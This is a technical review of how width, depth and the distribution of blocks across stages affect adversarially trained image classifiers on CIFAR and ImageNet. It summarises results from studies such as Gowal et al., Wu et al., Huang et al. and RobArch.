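An ensemble of sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide as the single wide network, has about the same number of parameters and needs about as many multiplications, but produces four times as many activations. Lobacheva and colleagues report that an ensemble of relatively few networks is only moderately slower than one wide network in both training and use.

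Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether an ensemble has any benefit that a larger single network can't provide. On CIFAR-10, they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WRN-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084. The two models' improvements over a single ResNet-18 were also strongly correlated across images, so the wide network helped on largely the same images as the ensemble.

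Abe and colleagues also tested whether, as is commonly believed, ensembles are especially good at recognising unusual data because their members disagree about it. Members disagreed more on images from a different source, but among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, they disagreed nearly as much on familiar sources as on unfamiliar ones. Performance on ordinary test data also predicted calibration error on shifted data in the same way for ensembles as for single networks.

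These findings are compatible with those of Lobacheva and colleagues because Abe and colleagues matched their networks by performance, not by parameter count. A wide network can therefore perform as well as an ensemble but need more parameters. For a fixed number of parameters on CIFAR-100, there is better evidence for using several medium-width networks than one wide network. Whether the same is true for a deep, thin network is an open question, because Lobacheva and colleagues varied network size only through width.

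## Adversarial training at different widths and depths

Adversarial training, the most widely used defence against adversarial perturbations, trains a network on images that an attack has altered. Adding layers or channels raises the robust accuracy of networks trained this way. In the most thorough comparison of widths and depths, adding depth improved robustness more per parameter than adding width. The strength of the training objective and the amount of training data usually matter more than width or depth.

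### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the loss on the worst allowed version of each image instead:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a perturbation and S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

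For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution. Let m be the margin, w the list of weights and ε the limit on each pixel value. The worst perturbation moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that hurts, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(−(m − ε × Σ|w_i|)))

With 3,072 weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, every margin falls by about 0.96. Using fewer or smaller weights makes this drop smaller, but may also reduce the classifier's margins on clean images.

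No such formula exists for a deep network, so training approximates the worst perturbation with a few steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues tested this approximation by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found that the runs ended at different perturbations but with similar losses, and concluded that a much worse perturbation would be hard to find using gradients. Croce and Hein's results with AutoAttack showed that this conclusion was too optimistic for some later defences.

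### Early evidence for larger networks

Mądry and colleagues expected adversarial training to need larger networks because the task is harder. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the small boxes of allowed perturbations around them. Separating the boxes then requires a boundary that bends, and a network needs more capacity to represent such a boundary.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how network size affects adversarial training. On MNIST, it repeatedly doubled the size of a small convolutional network. After adversarial training, the smallest versions gave every image the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate. The worst-case loss fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. The wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8%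 robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. These experiments show that a network can be too small for adversarial training, but they varied only width, so they don't show whether adding layers would have worked as well.

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) adversarially trained residual networks of different depths on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas the same change under ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Clean accuracy under ordinary training gained little beyond 200 layers, but robust accuracy was still rising at 638. The law of robustness also suggests that robust accuracy benefits more from larger networks than clean accuracy does.

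The attack in this experiment had to make the network classify each image as a class chosen at random from the 1,000. This is harder than causing just any mistake, so the robust accuracies are not comparable with those from untargeted attacks. Xie and Yuille also didn't widen any network for comparison.

Details of the training method affected robust accuracy much more than depth did. A 152-layer network trained on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images had a robust accuracy of 20.9%, compared with 39.2% for one trained only on perturbed images. Xie and Yuille attribute the difference to batch normalisation, because clean and perturbed images produce different channel statistics. When they gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers, robust accuracy with mixed training rose to 38.3%.

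Robust accuracy also depended on the strength of the test attack. One 101-layer network scored 38.1% against PGD with 10 steps and 2.1% against PGD with 2,000 steps.

### A grid of shapes on CIFAR-10

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied width and depth together. They trained twelve shapes of wide residual network with Mądry and colleagues' objective and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They trained each shape both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra web images labelled by an ordinary classifier. They tested the networks with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD combined with another strong attack. Each cell in the table gives robust accuracy first without the extra images, then with them.

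| Layers | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80%, 58.41% | 51.79%, 59.81% | 51.78%, 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18%, 58.52% | 51.12%, 59.61% | 52.91%, 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89%, 59.47% | 52.18%, 60.44% | 53.19%, 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02%, 59.40% | 52.74%, 60.56% | 53.24%, 61.14% |

WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 each have just under 150 million parameters and took about five hours to train. The robust accuracy of the deeper network, WRN-46-15, was 0.96 points higher without the extra images and 0.66 points higher with them.

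The significance of these gaps depends on how much repeated runs differ. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 ten times and found a spread of 0.23 points without extra images and 0.25 with them. If these are standard deviations and also apply to the larger networks, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 or 0.35 points. The first gap is then about three standard deviations and the second about two. This is reasonable evidence for the deeper network, although Gowal and colleagues chose this pair from a larger grid.

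They also trained every setting twice and kept the run that did better on 1,024 validation images. This tends to raise the reported figures slightly but should not favour either shape much, because the choice between runs was not much better than random. Robust accuracy measured on so few images is uncertain by about 1.6 points, far more than the spread between runs.

In the rest of the grid, too, adding depth raised robust accuracy more per added parameter than adding width did, although width gave the larger total gain when extra images were used. Going from 28 to 46 layers, which multiplies the parameters by 1.8, raised robust accuracy by an average of 1.2 points without extra images and 1.0 with them. Going from k = 10 to k = 20, which quadruples the parameters, raised it by 1.3 and 1.8 points respectively.

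Under ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Zagoruyko and Komodakis's networks with k = 8 did worse at 40 layers than at 22. Adversarially trained networks showed no such decline up to 46 layers. With k = 20 and no extra images, increasing the depth from 28 to 46 layers raised robust accuracy from 51.78% to 53.24%. Clean accuracy rose only from 86.87% to 87.22%, well within its 1.2-point spread in the baseline runs.

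Some changes that add no parameters helped about as much as quadrupling the network's size. Averaging the weights over training raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by about 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 alone. TRADES, a different training objective that Hongyang Zhang and others introduced in 2019, raised it by 1.1 points.

### Correct predictions and stable predictions

A robust prediction has to be both correct and stable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured correctness and stability separately in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, and introduced perturbation stability as the measure of stability.

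Clean accuracy and stability limit robust accuracy but do not determine it. If a network classifies 85% of images correctly and 65% of its predictions are stable, robust accuracy must be between 50% and 65%, because at most 15% of its predictions can be both stable and wrong. Raising clean accuracy while lowering stability can therefore increase or decrease robust accuracy.

Wu and colleagues write the training objective as a sum of two terms for each image:

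L(x) + λ × max over x̂ of [ L(x̂) − L(x) ]

L(x) is the loss on the clean image, and x̂ is that image after an allowed perturbation. The second term penalises the increase in loss that the perturbation causes, and λ sets the strength of this regularisation. With λ = 1, the clean losses cancel and the sum is Mądry and colleagues' objective. TRADES replaces the second term with a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change, and this measure does not depend on the true label.

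The experiments used 34-layer networks with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10, trained with TRADES three times for each setting. Earlier researchers had tuned the usual value of λ, 6, on a smaller network. The table compares this value with the one that gave each width its highest robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Widening factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
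|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

With λ fixed at 6, widening raised clean accuracy and lowered stability. The network with widening factor 5 slightly beat the one with factor 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations and that increasing width can reduce robustness if λ stays the same.

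The reversal between factors 5 and 10 is weak evidence, because the gap is 0.27 points and the spread over three runs of the wider network was 0.39. The reversal also depends on the attack. When Wu and colleagues attacked networks of the same two shapes with three other methods, including AutoAttack's FAB and Square Attack, the wider network was better by 0.55 to 0.88 points. On CIFAR-100 too, factor 5 was ahead under PGD and factor 10 was ahead under the other three attacks.

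The fall in stability is also hard to interpret on its own, because wrong predictions can be stable too. In the widest network with λ = 6, 67.25% of images were stable but only 54.18% were robust, so 13.07% were stable but wrong. The network misclassified 15.10% of images, which means about 87% of its wrong predictions were stable, compared with 64% of its correct ones. This may be because PGD normally pushes an image away from its true class, which does little to change a prediction that is already wrong.

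A narrow network makes more mistakes, which by itself raises its overall stability. Under TRADES, the stable share of correctly classified images was 62.7% with a widening factor of 1, 64.5% with 5 and 63.8% with 10, so the widest network's correct predictions were no less stable than the narrowest's. Under Mądry and colleagues' objective, the share fell from 62.1% to 59.3% and then 58.5%. This fall may be partly due to harder images that only the wider networks classify correctly, since predictions on those images are probably easier to change.

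### The theoretical argument about width

Wu and colleagues explain lower stability through the local Lipschitz constant, which covers only inputs near a given image. Applied to the loss, it limits the regularisation term. If the constant near an image is K, a perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε × K. They then show that, for a network with H layers of width m, K is at most of order

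√(m × H)

Doubling the width therefore raises this limit by a factor of about 1.4. The proof relies on the kernel theory of lazy training and needs several assumptions:

- The network is fully connected, with ReLUs but no shortcuts or batch normalisation.
- Training leaves the first and last layers fixed and keeps the others within a distance proportional to 1/√m of their initial weights.
- The perturbation size ε is less than c / (H⁶ × (log m)³), where c is a small constant.

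The last condition excludes realistic attacks. With 34 layers and a width of 640, ε has to be below about 2.4 × 10⁻¹² times c, whereas a perturbation that changes every pixel value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The result is also only an upper bound, so its rise does not prove that the constant itself rises. The later bound by Zhu and colleagues falls again once the network is wide enough.

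The formula grows in the same way with depth and width, so it does not favour depth over width either. Cutting the number of layers to a quarter and doubling the width leaves the parameter count about the same but lowers √(m × H) by a factor of 1.4. For equal parameters, the argument predicts an advantage for the wider, shallower network. Gowal and colleagues instead found an advantage for the deeper, narrower WRN-46-15 over WRN-28-20.

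Measurements give the argument some support. Wu and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constant during training from the largest gradient over the ten steps of each attack, and found that it was generally larger in wider networks. But they used the gradient of the loss, which also depends on the size of the logits, so some of the increase may reflect more confident predictions.

### Stronger regularisation for wider networks

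The practical advice does not depend on the theorem. The best λ was 9, 12 and 18 for widening factors of 1, 5 and 10. Tuning λ raised the widest network's robust accuracy under PGD by 2.25 points, to 0.82 points above that of the tuned network with factor 5. At these settings, all three networks had a stability of almost exactly 72%, and the wider ones were more robust because their clean accuracy was higher.

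Tuning λ on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues devised a way to carry the setting over from a narrow one. They first find the best λ for a narrow network and record the ratio between its clean loss and its regularisation term at the end of training. While a wider network trains, they raise λ whenever its regularisation term is too large relative to its clean loss and lower λ when it is too small. For WRN-34-10, this led to a λ of 16.4 and a robust accuracy of 56.46%, practically the same as manual tuning. The method took 50 GPU-hours, including the work on the narrow network, compared with 192 for six manual trials.

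The improvement held under AutoAttack, though the figures were lower. WRN-34-10 reached 54.73% with adjusted regularisation, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network of the same shape. Wu and colleagues also used a different learning-rate schedule to limit overfitting, which may account for part of the 1.65-point difference. With extra unlabelled images, WRN-28-10 reached 60.02% and WRN-28-20 reached 61.84%.

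These results are compatible with those of Gowal and colleagues. A wider network can lose some stability and still gain robust accuracy if it makes enough additional correct predictions. The grid uses the same objective for every shape, so it measures the effect of enlarging a network alone. Wu and colleagues tuned λ, so their results measure what each width can achieve with a suitable value. The widening factors in their main experiment also stop at 10, the smallest in the grid.

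The advantage of depth is somewhat uncertain because the training objective was fixed. Gowal and colleagues found that WRN-28-10 gained 0.9 to 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 alone when trained with perturbations 10% or 20% larger than those in the test, so the standard objective was somewhat too weak for it. If wider networks need an even stronger objective, WRN-28-20 may have had more to gain from tuning than WRN-46-15, and the 0.96-point gap between them could shrink or disappear. Deeper networks may also need a larger λ, but neither study varied λ and depth together.

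### More parameters or more data

A larger network also costs more to train, and the same computation could go towards more training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how best to divide it. Efficiency matters here because ten attack steps make each training step about nine times as expensive as usual. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted formulas for the loss, including

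loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second shrinks as D grows, but E remains no matter how large N and D become. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

With good images, ten times the computation is best divided into about 3 times the parameters and 3.3 times the images, so network size and data grow at nearly the same rate. With the worst images in the study, a simpler fit gave about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the images, because adding poor images helps little.

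A WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters held the previous record of 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. According to the fitted formulas, it was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters. The smaller network allowed about 3.4 times as many image presentations and reached 71.59%. The amount of data changed along with the shape, so this comparison does not show that a deep, narrow shape is better.

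The formula has no term for shape. No two of the eight networks have the same parameter count but different widths, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of width. It does show that a network can have too many parameters for its training budget, so any comparison at a fixed number of images is incomplete.

Results for a single shape show how much data contributes. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 reached 57.20% on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.88% with the extra web images. Later researchers reached 70.69% with the same shape and as many as 50 million synthetic images. That is 13.5 points higher than with CIFAR-10 alone, though better training methods also contributed.

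Size contributed less over the ranges tested. In Gowal and colleagues' best recipe with extra images, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, which has seven times the parameters, added about 3.1 points. Without extra images, going from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16 added only 0.34 points. Size and data therefore each seem to add more when the other is increased, as the scaling law also implies.

Robustness to other kinds of alteration can follow a different pattern. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 published image models with visible alterations such as geometric masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an attack success rate 13.4 points lower, while a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a rate only 3.2 points lower. However, most of the models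 had no adversarial training, their designs differed, and the larger ones tended to have more training data. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether more parameters or more data would help more in adversarial training.

### Current records and their limit

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. This was the record in 2024, and later methods may have passed it. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust and ordinary networks, does not provide a newer record because its CIFAR-10 networks have robust accuracies of only 27% to 64% at this limit.

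Robust accuracy has also improved on other tests without a change in network shape. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which caps the overall length of the perturbation, a WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse, a modification that researchers apply after adversarial training, has a robust accuracy of 87.28%. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 had 80.53% at practically the same limit in 2020. On ImageNet at 4/255, a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse reaches 62.12%.

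For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computation. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the fitted curve by almost nine orders of magnitude.

A small test with people gave a similar limit. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Their accuracy on the full test set would average 90.46% if they classified all the other images correctly. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like another class. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

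## Distributing layers and channels across stages

A network's total depth and widening factor don't specify how its blocks and channels are distributed across stages. WRN-34-10 has five blocks in each of its three stages (5-5-5). Rearranged as 9-5-1 or 1-5-9, it would still have 15 blocks, the same widening factor and about the same computation. But a block in the last stage has 16 times as many weights as one in the first, so the 9-5-1 network would have about 18 million parameters and the 1-5-9 network about 74 million. Under adversarial training, robust accuracy also varies with the arrangement, and the most robust networks have a small last stage.

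### Shrinking the last stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of the three stages of WRN-34-10, giving each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks. They trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with Mądry and colleagues' objective and tested them with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Networks with about 20 million parameters differed by as much as 6 points in robust accuracy, and some with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million.

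The five most robust of the 125 networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best was 9-7-1, with a robust accuracy of about 54% and 22.2 million parameters, less than half as many as WRN-34-10. The standard 5-5-5 arrangement ranked 45th. Choosing the best network by its test results tends to overstate its accuracy, but the pattern also held when Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

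The results for width were similar. Reducing the last stage's widening factor from 10 to 4, which leaves 256 channels instead of 640, gave 54.99% with 17.05 million parameters, against about 52% for WRN-34-10. Halving all the widths of this 10-10-4 network still gave 54.07%, with only 4.27 million parameters. However, a widening factor of 2 in the last stage was too small, and a network without that stage scored about 2 points lower than WRN-34-10. Combining the best depth and width arrangements gave no further improvement.

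Huang and colleagues doubled the 10-10-4 widths to 20-20-8 so that the resulting network, WRN-34-R, would have about as many parameters as the uniform WRN-34-12 (68.1 million and 66.5 million, respectively). Each table cell gives robust accuracy for WRN-34-12, then WRN-34-R. MART is a training method that gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies.

| Training images | Training method | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
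|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues' objective | 53.09%, 55.35% | 49.18%, 50.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 56.01%, 57.66% | 51.83%, 53.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 57.95%, 59.13% | 51.21%, 52.48% |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra images | Robust self-training | 65.56%, 66.51% | 60.96%, 61.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mądry and colleagues' objective | 27.61%, 29.02% | 24.42%, 25.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 29.48%, 29.92% | 24.85%, 25.23% |

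WRN-34-R is ahead in every row, but its lead with the standard objective on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.9 under AutoAttack. It also needs about twice the computation of WRN-34-12. Channels in the early stages have few weights but operate at high resolution, so matching the parameter counts gave WRN-34-R the advantage of more computation.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, by a different team (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022), provides the figures for a fairer test. The team trained both networks three times with TRADES, along with WRN-46-14, a uniform network that needs nearly as much computation as WRN-34-R and has almost twice as many parameters.

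| Network | Parameters | Relative computation | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5M | 1.0 | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1M | 2.0 | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128M | 1.9 | 52.63% | 26.28% |

These results confirm the advantage over WRN-34-12, but the advantage over a uniform network with similar computation is only about half as large on CIFAR-10 and nearly zero on CIFAR-100. Shrinking the last stage clearly saves parameters, but its benefit for a fixed amount of computation is smaller.

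### The Lipschitz explanation

Huang and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off. A network needs enough capacity to learn the perturbed images, but extra layers and channels may also make its output more sensitive to the input. For a fully connected network whose weights are independent normal random numbers, they show that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product, over all layers j, of

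(√h_{j−1} + √h_j) × σ_j

Here h_j is the width of layer j and σ_j is the standard deviation of its weights. Quadrupling the width of every layer doubles each factor if σ stays the same, but in practice wider layers usually have smaller weights. Under He initialisation, σ is √(2/h) and every factor is about 2.83, whatever the width. The version for convolutions is also doubtful because the entries of a convolution's matrix are not independent, since the same few weights are applied at every position.

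The formula also gives no reason to shrink the last stage rather than another. Cutting any stage's channels to 40% of their original number multiplies the factor of each layer inside that stage by about 0.63.

Their measurements are more useful. For each test image, they used PGD to estimate the largest change in the network's output relative to the size of the perturbation, then averaged over images. Shrinking the last stage lowered this average and raised perturbation stability. Narrowing the first stage made its blocks less sensitive but not the whole network. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but lowered clean accuracy and stability, so robust accuracy did not improve.

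Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage influences sensitivity most directly because it is closest to the output, which is plausible but untested. The measured sensitivity also depends on the size of the logits, so the rise in perturbation stability is better evidence.

Less overfitting doesn't seem to explain this result, even though the last stage of a uniform network contains about three quarters of the weights. With the standard objective, the robust accuracy of WRN-34-R under PGD fell by 4.3 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, while that of WRN-34-12, a uniform network of the same size, fell by 3.2.

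### A scaling rule for CIFAR-10

*Revisiting Residual Networks* explores many more arrangements. The researchers trained all 343 networks with 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks in each stage, and all 512 networks with one of eight widening factors, from 4 to 20, in each stage. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether larger networks were more robust. This measure depends on how often the larger network in a pair is also the more robust one, across all pairs. It equals 1 if the larger network is always more robust and 0 if it is more robust half the time.

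They found no substantial correlation between robust accuracy and either depth or width. Networks with the same computation also differed widely in robust accuracy. In Gowal and colleagues' grid, robust accuracy generally rose with size, but they enlarged all stages together. The two results are compatible because a collection that includes every arrangement contains many large networks with most of their blocks or channels in the wrong stages.

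The most robust networks at each total depth divided most of their blocks evenly between the first two stages and had fewer in the third. The least robust had most of their blocks in the third stage. The best widths were also small in the third stage and largest in the second. Averaging over the top networks gave these proportions:

- Blocks in the three stages: 2 : 2 : 1
- Widening factors in the three stages: 2 : 2.5 : 1

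Next, the researchers varied the balance between depth and width at a fixed amount of computation. They described it by the share

r = total blocks / (total blocks + total of the three widening factors)

The ratio r is the number of blocks divided by the number of blocks plus the sum of the widening factors. Robust accuracy rose with r up to about 0.7, then fell quickly. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its r is 12/42, or 0.29. For WRN-70-16, r is 33/81, or 0.41. By this rule, both standard networks are much too wide for their depth.

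The smallest network built with the rule, WRN-A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so r is exactly 0.7. It has 74 convolutional layers but needs about the same computation as the 28-layer WRN-28-10. To build a larger network, a designer multiplies the block counts and widening factors by the same number. Doubling both takes eight times the computation.

WRN-A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters and needs eight times the computation. The larger network's size gave it little advantage, because the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 alone. In the same experiments, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.66% to 52.80%.

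The gain from this rule also overlaps with gains from other changes. According to *Revisiting Residual Networks*, rescaling alone adds about 2.5 points under AutoAttack compared with standard wide networks, and a redesigned residual block alone adds about 3. Together they add only a little over 3.5.

Huang and colleagues found no benefit from combining their best depth and width arrangements, but they had selected these separately and had not searched for the best balance between total depth and total width. The later rule succeeded by adding that search.

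### Deeper and narrower networks on ImageNet

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so two studies by another team used single-step adversarial training for most of their comparisons. This method computes each perturbation with one gradient step and needs only about 15 passes through the data. However, it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but fails against stronger ones.

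In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the number of blocks in each stage of ResNet-50 while keeping about 26 million parameters. The standard network has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages. The best arrangement, with 5, 8, 13 and 1, raised robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack at 4/255 from 30.43% to 33.33%, and clean accuracy from 56.09% to 57.35%.

Removing two blocks from the last stage saves about 9 million parameters, enough to offset the parameters in the 13 blocks added to earlier stages. Each added block takes about as much computation as one in the last stage, so total computation rises by more than half. As with WRN-34-R, some of the gain may come from this extra computation.

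The exact arrangement seems less important than the small last stage. A network with 3, 24, 5 and 2 blocks in its four stages reached 32.65%. Adding stages lowered the result to between 26% and 30% for five-stage networks and to 20% for the only six-stage network.

In a follow-up, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, proposed a width-to-depth ratio that works for any number of stages:

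ratio = average of W_i / D_i over all stages except the last

D_i is the number of blocks in stage i, and W_i is the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 such channels in its first three stages, so its ratio is

(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = (21.3 + 32 + 42.7) / 3 = 32

In one study of randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, robust accuracy tended to fall as the width-to-depth ratio rose. Networks with ratios close to zero also did badly because training became unstable. The most robust 10% of networks, at all three perturbation limits tested, had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5.

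Moving ResNet-50 towards this range raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 30.59% to 33.87%. The standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.10 points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The boundaries of the range are less certain because it is unclear how to count channels. The improved ResNet-50 has listed widths of 36, 72 and 140 in its first three stages, which give a ratio of 9.0. But a network this narrow would have far fewer than the stated 26 million parameters. The parameter count fits if the 3×3 convolutions split their channels into two groups and the listed widths count only one group. Counting both groups gives a ratio of 18, which is outside the recommended range.

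*RobArch* compares increasingly deep and narrow networks at about 25 million parameters. These networks also split their channels into two groups, and the ratios below include both groups.

| Blocks per stage | Width-to-depth ratio | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-1 | 147.7 | 54.28% | 29.10% | 11.83% |
| 2-4-7-1 | 64.5 | 57.25% | 31.52% | 13.59% |
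| 4-6-10-1 | 34.4 | 57.08% | 32.32% | 14.46% |
| 5-8-13-1 | 23.9 | 57.24% | 33.05% | 15.36% |
| 8-12-20-2 | 12.7 | 57.74% | 33.15% | 14.87% |
| 10-16-26-2 | 8.8 | 61.36% | 27.23% | 5.67% |
| 20-32-52-4 | 3.2 | 55.76% | 31.31% | 13.03% |

Robust accuracy at 4/255 rises by four points from the shallowest network to the one with 27 blocks, then levels off. At 54 blocks, clean accuracy jumps while robust accuracy collapses, which is typical of catastrophic overfitting. The network with 108 blocks does not collapse, so greater depth doesn't always cause catastrophic overfitting. But it is still less robust than the network with 27 blocks, which suggests a limit to useful depth even when training is stable.

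Counting both groups puts the network that collapsed inside the recommended range and the one with 27 blocks outside it. Counting only one group halves every ratio in the table and reverses their positions. Under either count, these results support making ResNet-50 deeper and narrower, but they don't identify an exact optimum.

Whether deepening or widening worked better also depended on the network's size. When Peng and colleagues enlarged their improved network from 26 to 46 million parameters, deepening it gave 42.06% and widening it gave 41.43%. At 104 million, widening the 46-million-parameter network gave 43.81%, while two deeper and narrower alternatives gave 43.09% and 42.85%.

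### Where the rules agree and disagree

All four studies favour a small last stage on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Huang and colleagues also tested their width rule on ImageNet by narrowing the last stage of ResNet-50 to 40% and enlarging the whole network to restore its parameter count. Robust accuracy rose from 30.48% to 31.14%, a much smaller gain than Peng and colleagues got by moving blocks.

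The rules differ on where the blocks should go instead. On CIFAR-10, the best networks divide most of their blocks evenly between the first two stages. On ImageNet, the number of blocks should grow from the first stage to the third and then drop sharply. The networks differ in number of stages and input image size, so neither arrangement transfers directly to the other dataset.

Findings on the balance between depth and width agree more closely. Applying the ratio from *Robust Principles* to the CIFAR networks gives the following values.

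| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels per stage | Width-to-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4-4-4 | 160-320-640 | 60 |
| WRN-34-12 | 5-5-5 | 192-384-768 | 57.6 |
| WRN-34-R | 5-5-5 | 320-640-512 | 96 |
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 80-224-192 | 10.9 |

WRN-A1's ratio is in the middle of the range of 7.5 to 13.5, although its designers used a different dataset, training method and formula. Larger networks built with the same rule have nearly the same ratio because their depth and width grow roughly in proportion. WRN-34-R is a counterexample, since it is more robust than WRN-34-12 even though its ratio is much further from the range. The two networks also differ in their last stage and total computation, which the ratio does not account for.

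The size of the gain depends on the training method. *Robust Principles* reports accuracy under AutoAttack for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, before and after applying all of its design changes. The changes raised the accuracy of a network the size of WRN-28-10 by 3.5 points with Mądry and colleagues' objective, but by only 0.3 with TRADES. With 50 million synthetic images, the gain for a network the size of WRN-70-16 was 0.4 points. The changes also include a different activation function, a different first layer and extra modules that rescale the channels, so these figures do not isolate the effect of shape.

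Attack strength can also change the ranking. In *RobArch*, the network with 42 blocks was 0.10 points more robust than the one with 27 blocks at 2/255 and 4/255, but 0.49 points less robust at 8/255. Peng and colleagues take this as an early sign of unstable training.

### Whether single-step training distorts the comparison

If some shapes are more prone to catastrophic overfitting than others, single-step training could make them look less robust than they would be with multi-step training. Peng and colleagues checked for this by training three networks both ways. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 30.43%, 36.61% and 39.88% with single-step training, and 39.66%, 45.67% and 48.19% with multi-step training. The networks ranked in the same order under both methods, with similar gaps between them.

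But the second and third networks differ from ResNet-50 in their first layer and residual blocks as well as in shape, so the check does not isolate the effect of shape. It also leaves out the deepest networks in the range, where training is most likely to fail.

Other results from the same experiments show how easily single-step training can fail. Reducing the first layer's kernel from 7×7 to 5×5 left robust accuracy at 0.09%, although clean accuracy rose to 59.59%. ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, reached only 10.51% under PGD with single-step training. *Robust Principles* lists 41.60% for ConvNeXt-T under the stronger AutoAttack when it is trained with a multi-step method adapted to it, above the 34.96% of ResNet-50. The different training recipe explains some of this reversal, but single-step results can't rank every design.

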